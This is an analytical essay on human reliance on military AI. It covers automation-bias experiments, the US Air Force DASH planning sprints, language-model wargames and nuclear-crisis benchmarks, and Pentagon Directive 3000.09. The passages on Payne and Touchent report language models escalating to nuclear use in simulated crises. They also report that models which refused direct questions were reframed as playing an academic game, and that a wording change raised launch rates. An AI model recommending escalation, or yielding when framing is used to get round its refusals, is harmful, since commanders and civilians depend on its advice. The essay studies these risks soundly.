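|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 6 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |
| Right advice followed, out of 80 | 76 | 48 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 5% |
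| Under-reliance | 5% | 40% |
| Correct final answers | 82 | 67 |

The questionnaire does not distinguish the teams, although Team A accepts nearly all of the machine's advice and Team B rejects much of its good advice. Team A gets more answers right, but only because the machine is usually right. If the machine were right in only 40 rounds and both teams kept their habits, Team A would get 56 answers right and Team B 81.

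The harm depends on the kind of mistake as well as the number. If following wrong advice means bombing a family, while rejecting correct advice means losing a target for a day, Team B's 33 mistakes could do less harm than Team A's 18.

### An aircraft test in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested reliance on a machine's advice among 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with no time limit, and learned after each whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

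After most answers, participants read a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst. They also read that this adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because beginners overestimate how much they understand (the Dunning-Kruger effect). To test this, they scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, exposure to the subject and practical experience. In their statistical model, people with the lowest score changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

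The rise is better supported than the fall. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions fully correctly, so the sample contained very few experts. The published coefficients also suggest that the 16 per cent is the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86. At 0.86 the same coefficients give about 19 per cent, close to the figure for complete beginners.

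A bigger problem with calling the middle of this curve "automation bias" is that the main measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A person who switches often may therefore be gullible or may be correcting mistakes.

A smaller analysis in the appendix looks at people who had done badly in practice and compares their helpful changes of answer (from wrong to right) with their harmful ones (from right to wrong). The helpful share rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased. This is the study's best evidence that knowledge of AI improves judgement, because it shows people becoming more selective about which advice they take.

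Participants changed their answers most often when the advice came from a thoroughly tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they followed the AI more often than the human. Assurances about testing mainly influenced participants who already trusted AI, while those with below-average trust paid little attention to them.

### Cadets at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results of giving the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, offering a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

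| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Average trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Average AI knowledge score, from 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as predicted for easier rounds where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

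The researchers measured over-reliance only in the easier rounds, where enough of the aircraft was visible for a careful person to catch the mistake. Their main result is 3.9 per cent for the cadets and 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Judging by the number of rounds, these percentages include rounds in which the advice was right, so over-reliance was impossible. The last row comes from a model restricted to rounds with wrong advice, so it is closer to over-reliance as defined above. The 95 per cent confidence intervals in that row are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the comparison group.

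The cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the civilians on either measure, although the two groups' average trust in AI was almost the same. The cadets were also more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than people, by a margin of 6.9 percentage points, while civilians agreed by a margin of 26.6 points.

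Kahn and her co-authors conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. They point out that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in training, while the comparison group barely distinguished between them. This would be sensible outside the laboratory, but the researchers had randomised the description separately from the accuracy of the advice, so both kinds of adviser were right about half the time. The cadets were responding to an assurance, which is useful if it is honest, but a supplier's overly favourable test report could mislead them in the same way.

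The practice scores raise another doubt. Guessing between "friendly" and "enemy" gives the right answer half the time, so the comparison group's 52 per cent suggests that many of them had not learned the task, even without a time limit. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have little reason to defend a first answer. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which reduces this doubt, though five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

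The study's finding on under-reliance is weaker. It counts 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the comparison group's as "algorithm aversion", and concludes that cadets were as reluctant as the comparison group to accept correct advice. But only about half of the advice was correct. If 44.4 per cent of all rounds counted as aversion, cadets left their answer unchanged in almost nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. In many of those rounds, they had presumably already answered correctly and had no correction to reject. The comparison group probably started with more wrong answers and so had more chances to accept a correction. The groups could therefore differ in how readily they accept corrections, even though their totals are similar.

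Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. The comparison with human advisers is more informative. Cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from the human analyst as after advice from the AI, so there is no good evidence that they were averse to algorithms in particular.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

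*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports a much larger military study with a more realistic task. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced the article's abstract that August in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026).

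Despite the common fear of automation bias, one study found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding features that explained the machine's recommendations reduced the aversion and, according to the abstract, led participants to evaluate them more thoughtfully. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes what is probably the same project, led by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler. It compares AI tools with traditional, intelligence-based targeting in simulated decisions.

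This result is hard to reconcile with the officers' accounts of Gaza, though both could be true. Participants in an experiment can turn down a strike without a superior shouting for more targets. They are also told the expected harm to civilians, whereas the officers in Gaza worked from rough estimates and a fixed allowance. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post report, think that early reports of 20-second checks were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. In both accounts, the commanders' policy mattered more than whether individual reviewers liked algorithms.

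Aversion to a machine's advice doesn't necessarily reflect good judgement, either. A soldier who rejects a machine's recommendation because many civilians might die may be behaving admirably, but those civilians are no safer if the soldier would approve the same strike on a human analyst's word. It would be more useful to measure how often participants rejected bad strikes and accepted justified ones when the recommendations came from machines and from human analysts.

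### What officers say would earn their trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior officers. In October 2023 he gave a conjoint experiment to officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. In a conjoint experiment, people see invented profiles whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters.

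Each officer read nine profiles of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army had used in a large war. The profiles varied in nine features, such as precision, human control and the number of civilians killed. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Civilian deaths affected trust the most. Average trust was 0.47 at the highest number of deaths, and Lushenko estimates that moving from the lowest number to the highest reduced trust by 0.31. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted systems controlled jointly by people and machines (0.68) more than fully autonomous ones (0.59) or manually operated ones. International regulation raised trust by about 0.10 compared with no regulation, and regulation by the United States raised it almost as much. It made little difference whether the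 system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or which other countries had adopted it.

These officers evidently do not trust machines blindly. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," and then accepted that AI would be a big part of the future. Some doubt about any machine is reasonable, but calibrated trust should still rise as the machine improves.

The survey is less useful for predicting what officers would do with a target list. The profiles told officers how many civilians had died, which a commander cannot know before a strike. The officers also did not have to accept or reject any advice, so Lushenko measured trust rather than reliance. The article is about strategic decisions, but the profiles describe a technology used on the battlefield. He argues that officers probably judge AI by similar standards at every level of war. That may be true, but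 advice on whether to start a war is much harder to check than a weapon's precision.

His earlier work with Robert Sparrow on military cadets produced similar results. According to Kahn and colleagues, it showed that people in some military samples trust AI in theory but are conservative about how armed forces should use and supervise it. The West Point cadets' answers fit this well.

### Why people followed some wrong answers and not others

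*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion column in The Stanford Daily, describes recent research from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, which tested civilians. Participants followed an AI assistant's wrong answers about three-quarters of the time and felt more confident in their own answers even after it had misled them. A 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would accept a faulty answer rather than override it.

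Tripling the odds that people follow a wrong answer less than triples the rate at which they do so. If they would otherwise follow it 75 per cent of the time, the odds are three to one, and tripling them gives nine to one, or 90 per cent. A starting rate of 25 per cent would rise to 50 per cent. Either increase would matter in a headquarters, but the participants were not soldiers and nobody's life depended on their answers. Gupta is also using the research to argue against deference to military AI.

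The gap between three-quarters in this research and 8 per cent for the West Point cadets is too large for military education alone to explain. The aircraft test makes everyone commit to an answer before they receive advice, while people commonly ask an AI assistant because they do not have an answer yet. Someone who has already answered can compare their answer with the machine's and may take some pride in defending their own. Targeting software is often more like the assistant, because the officer first learns of a building or a person when the software flags it.

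In the rounds used to measure over-reliance, a cadet could also see from the wings and tail that the adviser was wrong. The researchers excluded the harder rounds, in which one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, because participants had no reliable way to check the advice. That is fair for measuring automation bias, but in many serious targeting errors the reviewer also lacks the information needed to spot the mistake. The Lavender reviewers, for example, could not tell from a phone number that its owner had given the phone to his brother.

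Skill at the task also reduces reliance. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice answer wrong changed their answer after AI advice over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. This fits the cadets' result and suggests that some apparent resistance to machines comes from skill at recognising aircraft. A cadet who is good at recognising aircraft might still accept a bad claim about a ship's cargo.

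The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate in the aircraft test. People changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was hidden. The increase was slightly larger for human advice, so people struggling with the task seem to look for help from either source. The Wharton result isolates the time limit better, at least in Gupta's account.

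Real automation also differs from these tests in how often it fails. The experimental advice was wrong about half the time, so an attentive person might become suspicious after a few rounds. A system that is right 99 times in 100 gives its users little practice in catching mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The cadets' 8 per cent is therefore probably too optimistic an estimate for a trusted system in daily use.

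High stakes could make people either more or less willing to follow a machine's advice. The Israeli experiments suggest that visible harm to civilians makes people more cautious about such advice. An incoming missile could make a crew less cautious, because they may die if they reject a true warning. An experiment that varies only the number of civilians at risk will not measure this second effect.

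### Explanations that persuade without helping

Armies often ask for AI that can explain itself, and the Israeli results make this look promising because explanations reduced aversion to the machine's advice. But lower aversion is an improvement only if people accept more correct advice without accepting too much wrong advice.

Take a yes-or-no question on which the machine contradicts the person's first answer. Let $p$ be the share of this advice that is right, $h$ the share of right advice that people follow, and $f$ the share of wrong advice that they follow. The share of correct final answers is

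$$A = p\,h + (1-p)(1-f)$$

Suppose an explanation is equally persuasive whether the machine is right or wrong, and raises both $h$ and $f$ by the same amount $d$. The change in accuracy is then

$$\Delta A = d\,(2p-1)$$

If people follow 20 percentage points more of the advice and the machine is right 80 per cent of the time, accuracy rises by 12 points. That gain comes entirely from the machine's accuracy, and ordering people to follow it more often would have had the same effect. If the machine is right half the time, as in the aircraft test, accuracy does not change. In the invented district from the first section, where about 15 per cent of the flags on buildings were right, accuracy would fall by 14 points. In all three cases, people trust the machine more and follow 20 points more of its wrong advice.

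Explanations can easily have this effect, because the features that caused the machine's error may also make its explanation convincing. "Long building, two lorries outside, resembles known stores" could accurately describe either a missile store or a bakery. An officer who reads it learns why the machine flagged the building but gets no new way to check whether it was right. The explanation also isn't independent information, since it comes from the same system and data.

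A display could instead show that the database entry is nine years old, or put the latest photograph next to the one the machine relied on. This would raise $h$ more than $f$, because it gives the officer a reason to accept good flags and reject bad ones. The word "can" in the title of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) is accurate, because the benefit depends on whether the reader can use the explanation to catch a mistake in the time available.

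Kahn and colleagues draw a similar lesson from a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs made people think critically about the output and check it independently. Explanations that were too simple, or that took too much mental effort, could make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The more thoughtful evaluation reported in *Black Box Warfare* is encouraging, but explanations should be judged by whether they help people reject more of the bad targets.

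### How much training can solve

The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence. The study compared people who had entered a military academy with people who had not, rather than trained cadets with untrained ones, and the two groups differed in much besides their lessons on AI.

The cadets all attended West Point, while the comparison group came from nine countries. Seventy-two per cent of the cadets were male, compared with 43 per cent of the other group. The cadets took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become commonplace, and at the request of a course director. West Point had also selected them from its applicants, and they could expect to use such systems in combat. Any of these differences might make a person more careful. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that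 recognising aircraft does not depend on technical knowledge, but they admit that they cannot prove training was the cause.

The study's statistical model gives reason to doubt that AI lessons explain the result. Being at West Point cut the odds of following wrong advice by about 60 per cent. After accounting for this, people with more background in AI were not measurably less likely to follow wrong advice. The model could not detect a curved relationship like the one in the nine-country survey, so this does not rule out an effect of knowledge. But general military education, selection or effort could explain the cadets' advantage just as well.

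Horowitz, more cautious than the headline, told Defense One that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues want similar tests on non-commissioned officers, other services and officers later in their careers. The last group matters a good deal because the people who approve strikes are usually older than the cadets and have had years to pick up their unit's habits.

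Those habits can work against formal lessons. Patriot crews' training taught them, among other things, to trust the system without question. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A course on cognitive bias will not give an officer permission to disregard such a procedure.

A survey removes most of the pressures that would test this training. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish, and they were not under fire and no one was waiting for their answer. Lushenko concedes that his own survey does not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis. Tiredness may make an officer accept whatever is on the screen because checking takes effort, or it may make the officer irritable and dismissive. Neither study can show which response is more common.

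Surveys also leave out the workload. A Carnegie Endowment essay on decision-support systems (2026) distinguishes their effect on how people respond to a recommendation from their effect on the scale and speed at which armies can generate lawful targets. The experiments described here measure only the first. If training halves the share of wrong targets an officer accepts, from 18 per cent to 9, but the software then presents four times as many wrong targets, the officer will approve twice as many as before.

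There is still a good case for training, because it is inexpensive and the cadets did well at something that matters. A better test would randomly assign officers to a course and measure both kinds of error before and after. The machine should be right most of the time, and some of its mistakes should be detectable only by asking for another source. The officers should then repeat the test after a night without sleep, with a long queue of targets and a superior asking why the list is late. If the trained officers still rejected more of the wrong targets without rejecting more of the right ones, armies would have much firmer grounds for relying on them.

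## Machine-written plans in headquarters, and who then decides

Researchers can count how often people accept wrong advice about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, but a battle plan has no single right answer to check against. In US Air Force experiments in 2025, the best software wrote plans in under a minute and 97 per cent of them counted as workable, while people typically took 19 minutes and fewer than half of their plans passed. These figures are the Air Force's own and measure only whether a plan would work. Language models look worse in simulated crises, where they must judge whether to use force at all.

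### Six thousand solutions in an hour

The experiments belong to a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In two-week sprints, serving operators and software developers met in Las Vegas to build small programs for one part of battle management and try them in simulated battles. The first took place in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

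In the second experiment, that August, software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people working without it, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The U.S. Department of War (the Pentagon) added that two companies' programs had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The programs were about as accurate as people.

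A commander who spent 30 seconds on each of those 6,000 solutions would need 50 hours. In practice, software would have to discard nearly all of them before anyone looked, and the commander would choose among the few left, so the extra options help only if the software keeps the good ones.

In one case only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, although the department says a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts an official's measured account of the sprint with the "unbridled enthusiasm" of the press release.

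### The best machine against the typical human

The most striking figures come from the third sprint, in September. The fullest account of it is Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), written for the public affairs office of an Air Force command and control wing. Six industry teams and one Air Force team took part, and American, British and Canadian operators tested their tools.

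The task was to draw up courses of action, which are sequences of steps to carry out a commander's intent. A problem might involve striking a distant target or moving aircraft to another base. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the effort, gave the example of a bomber that can approach its target from several directions. Each route has its own dangers and needs its own support, such as tanker aircraft, reconnaissance, cyber attacks or strikes on air defences. The number of combinations grows quickly, and a tired person may forget to include a tanker, but a program can check the fuel and timing of every combination.

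However, the comparison favours the software because it sets the best of seven tools against typical human performance. Suppose all seven were equally good and 85 per cent of their plans were viable. If evaluators scored 30 plans from each tool, the highest scorer would get about 93 per cent by luck alone. Luck could therefore make an ordinary tool look outstanding, though it could not explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 per cent. A headquarters buying one of these tools needs to know how the other six did, but Henley gives no figures for them.

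She also does not say who decided which plans were viable, or by what rule. If the main test was whether the aircraft had enough fuel and arrived on time, software that calculates fuel and timing was bound to do well. The result would be more convincing if experienced planners had scored the plans without knowing which ones a machine had written.

The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects manually, such as by closing an airfield. Real plans, whether written by people or machines, would probably fail more often than these. Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations this time. How encouraging this is depends on how closely anyone could inspect so much output.

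Operators began the sprint sceptical and ended it more confident. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, from an airborne control squadron, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Such trust is sensible if the operator can tell which parts of a plan are wrong, and Nguyen probably could, because she knew how difficult such plans are to build. But Henley does not report how many bad machine plans operators repaired or let through, so the growth in trust could have been well calibrated or simply a response to convenient software.

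### Experts and language models in one crisis

Everyone in a planning exercise can agree that the bomber should reach its target and come home, but leaders in a crisis also have to weigh one aim against another. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to 214 national-security experts in 48 teams and to the language models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current products.

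In the game, an American carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The players advise the president twice, first on rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon and then on how to respond after the weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Each model wrote a discussion among six imaginary advisers and then gave their decision.

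The researchers compared how often human experts and models chose each of 21 actions. They found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models did not resemble the experts more closely. With only 48 human teams, the study may have missed some real differences. All three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to use the AI weapon, but only for automated targeting.

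Telling a model what the commander wants may not be enough to control it. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 selected firing at the Chinese vessels more often, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. Protecting American lives came first, and the model may have treated that as a reason to shoot. A human adviser could have asked the president how much risk to the sailors was acceptable.

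The discussions differed even more than the decisions. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that every adviser was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the outcome. A commander who replaced a staff meeting with a simulated one would miss objections that might have changed the decision.

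### Nuclear crises played by newer models

Two years later, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

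Payne counted the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne warns that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

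The 95 per cent figure may overstate actual nuclear use, because it seems to cover every action at or above a certain point on Payne's scale, and some of the higher steps are threats. In one game, Claude chose a strategic nuclear threat as a way of "staying below actual nuclear use".

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A random accident could also push a nuclear-level action further up the scale. Payne reports that accidents produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars, a point discussed in a critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*.

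An article in War on the Rocks, an online security journal, describes a small experiment that ran such crises without set goals or a menu of moves. It suggests that the game's objectives cause the escalation, rather than the models' disposition. The experiment had only three cases with a few runs each and changed two things at once, so it does not settle the question.

If the suggestion is right, the models are less aggressive than Payne's results imply. But a headquarters still has a problem, because if staff ask for a plan to win by six o'clock, the software may put winning and the deadline above everything else, even if the staff did not mean it to.

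### Do the games predict real advice?

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, offers no reward for winning. Eight models from 2025 and early 2026 recommended actions in 151 expert-written scenarios, with real countries as the decision-makers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, though recommendations to threaten their use ranged from 8 to 22 per cent.

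This looks like the opposite of Payne's result, but part of the gap is arithmetic. His 21 games contained 329 turns with two decisions each, or about 31 decisions a game. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

$$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 0.47$$

A habit that looks rare in single answers could therefore appear in nearly half of long crises. Payne's rules and his way of counting probably explain part of the gap between that figure and 95 per cent.

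The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a different order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who sees only one answer cannot know that the next would have been different. Running the question several times and showing the commander how the answers varied would be more useful than adjusting the software to give the same answer every time, which would only hide the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

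Small changes in wording can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in a game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory at no risk. Four of them launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every condition. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93 per cent. An office could easily put such an instruction in a standard template to make the software's reasoning easier to read.

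Touchent also provides good evidence that models behave differently when playing a game than when giving advice. When he asked directly about nuclear use, several models refused to answer, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A system in a real headquarters would have its own instructions, documents and users, and might behave differently again. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately.

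They have no human answers to their scenarios either, so nobody knows whether five officers would agree with each other more often than five runs of a model. They leave this to future research. The most direct comparison with experts is therefore still the one by Lamparth and colleagues, which used models that are now long out of date.

### Mission command when everyone sees the same picture

Under mission command, which leaves the method to subordinates, a brigade might tell a battalion to keep a bridge open until dark so that another unit can cross the river. If the battalion finds the bridge mined and a ford unguarded, it can use the ford without asking, because its officers know the aim is to get the other unit across.

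Armies delegate in this way partly because a distant headquarters cannot see enough, or plan fast enough, to do otherwise. Software that shares data and drafts plans weakens that reason, but it could move decisions either up or down the chain of command. Because both levels can now see the same information, senior officers could decide everything, or they could leave more to the battalion, which can now produce plans that once required a large staff.

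In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld describes the history of command as an endless search for certainty. An organisation that lacks the information for a task can try to process more of it, or can reorganise to need less, for instance by giving small units the means to act alone. Van Creveld thought that reorganising had generally served armies better. In Vietnam, helicopters and radios let American battalion, brigade and division commanders circle above a single company in a firefight, each supervising the one below.

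DASH's figures help to show when a headquarters could take over planning, although DASH did not compare levels of command. Suppose a headquarters has 12 battalions, each of which needs a new plan every hour. One planning team that takes 19 minutes per plan would need 228 minutes to plan for all 12, so it has to delegate. Software that takes one minute per plan would need only 12 minutes, which makes central control possible. But if an officer then spends five minutes checking each plan, the total rises to 72 minutes and the headquarters falls behind again. The headquarters can keep central control only if it adds many more reviewers or barely reviews the plans.

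More options also do not provide the certainty that van Creveld's commanders wanted, because three hundred solutions to one problem can all depend on the same guess about where the enemy is.

Alberts and Hayes, who treat command as something a group can share, favour the second prediction. They describe a command system by who has the right to decide, who communicates with whom and who receives information. Sharing data changes who receives information and usually who communicates with whom. Commanders still choose who has the right to decide, and Alberts and Hayes would give more of that right to the people closest to the action. Their case is especially strong when an enemy jams the links, because a battalion used to making its own decisions can carry on.

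However, giving lower-level commanders the formal decision may change less than it seems to. If 12 battalion commanders each approve a plan from the same software with the same settings, the plans will share its assumptions, and one mistake could affect all 12. Mission command needs subordinates who can depart from the plan when they see a better option, such as crossing a river at a ford the plan did not use. The experiments have not tested whether planning software makes junior officers more or less likely to do this.

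### Cheap prediction and valuable judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay would expect the human part of the work to become more valuable. Their paper *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) starts from the economic principle that when something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. Cheaper cars, for example, increase the demand for petrol. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, and by judgement they mean deciding what matters and how much. AI makes prediction less expensive, so good data and good judgement should become more valuable. Machines can safely make more of the decisions when the data are good and the goal is clear, but people should decide when the data are poor and the aims conflict.

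The experiments broadly fit this. The DASH planners had goals a program can calculate, such as arriving on time with enough fuel, and the best software did very well. In the Taiwan Strait game, players had to weigh sailors' lives against the risk of a wider war, and the models differed from the experts and from each other.

An army can neglect human judgement even when it becomes more valuable. According to intelligence officers, a program used in Gaza produced thousands of names, which made careful review more important, but the army cut that review to about 20 seconds a name.

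Language models also make prediction and judgement harder to tell apart. They write a recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike in the same fluent prose as a fuel calculation, although the recommendation depends on how much danger a country should accept. A plan can keep the two separate by stating the trade-off openly. "The northern route saves 40 minutes and exposes two more crews to missile fire" lets the commander decide whether the time saved justifies the risk. Calling the northern route "optimal" assumes an answer to that question without showing the trade-off.

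### Judging a plan by its fit

Even a commander who keeps that choice has to know whether to trust the plan. The usual test is how reliable the software has been. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, accepts this test for a program that identifies enemy vehicles, because somebody can check its answers. He thinks it works badly for plans and forecasts, because the best available plan may still fail and a plan may succeed only by coincidence.

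Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, such as what an enemy general intends, which have no answer that anyone can verify beforehand. For mysteries, he would judge whether the people and machines together fit the situation well enough to understand it and adapt. He divides this fit into three parts.

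The table applies them to an invented plan. Software recommends moving 12 fighters from their main base to a small coastal airfield by five in the morning because it predicts a missile attack at dawn. The questions follow Pfaff's definitions, but the tests are suggestions for how a staff might measure each one.

| Kind of fit | Question about this plan | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Representational: the system detects and clearly presents what matters | Does the display show that the coastal runway floods after heavy rain? | Put known errors into the data and count how many the staff find |
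| Inferential: its explanations are plausible and suit the context | Does the evidence point to an attack on the base, or could the enemy want the fighters to move? | Remove one piece of evidence and see whether the explanation changes as it should |
| Adaptive: decisions come in time, and feedback changes them | If the fuel lorries are late, does anyone reconsider the move itself or only its timing? | Time the revision and count how often the staff reconsider the aim |

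A staff could measure the first fairly well, but the second mainly in exercises, where the organisers know what the enemy is doing. The third is easy to time but hard to judge, because a staff that reconsiders its aim every hour may be adaptable or indecisive.

Pfaff wants staffs to repeat these assessments in every decision cycle and watch for drift. Trust then rests on a track record again, but a more useful one, because it covers the whole team in its present surroundings. He says this kind of trust needs only enough success, just as predators don't have to catch all the prey they chase. The comparison suits decisions that a commander makes many times and can survive getting wrong. If the fighters land at an airfield the enemy has already targeted, the staff may not get another cycle to learn from the mistake.

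Pfaff's wish for "cognitive resonance" between people and machine outputs also carries a risk, because a plan may resonate with a staff by repeating what they already believe. The *Vincennes* crew mistook an airliner for an attacking F-14, and would have found a plan for dealing with an F-14 convincing.

### Officers who no longer plan

All of these checks depend on someone who can recognise a bad plan. People tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right, and Pfaff warns that their skills may also decay, perhaps too far to recover when needed.

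The evidence for this among staff officers is thin. The studies Pfaff cites deal with topics such as attention spans and essay writing. The closest military parallel is the Patriot crews, who lost their skill at tracking aircraft after years of concentrating on missiles. Planning is a different task, and some officers may learn faster by comparing dozens of machine-made plans than by making a few of their own.

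Still, the concern is reasonable, because making a plan teaches an officer things that the finished plan does not contain. An officer who has tried three routes and found that each failed when the tanker arrived late will check the tanker first when a machine proposes a fourth. Nguyen could call a plan an 80 per cent solution because she had some idea of what the other 20 per cent was. An officer who has only edited machine-written plans may not know what is missing, and in 15 years that officer could be the colonel who approves them. Mission command would also suffer, since a subordinate who cannot criticise a plan has little basis for departing from it.

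A headquarters could test for this each year by giving officers plans with known faults and counting how many they find without the software. If heavy users of the software got worse while others did not, the decline would be hard to dismiss.

Practice would also take little time. At the speeds reported from DASH, a staff that wrote one plan in ten by hand would average 2.8 minutes per plan, against one minute with software alone and 19 without it. If the staff wrote its version before looking at the machine's, it would have an independent plan to compare with it.

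## Who sets the limits: directives, commanders, suppliers and legislatures

American rules mostly let a headquarters decide whether to adopt measures such as giving its officers ten minutes for each target or making them write some plans by hand. The Pentagon's main directive on machines and the use of force covers weapons but probably not the software that recommends targets. In 2026 one supplier, the AI company Anthropic, tried to keep two limits in its contract terms. The Pentagon cut the company off, and two federal courts have since issued opposing rulings.

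### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012. The current version dates from January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing revised in March 2026. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, although some news reports have said it does.

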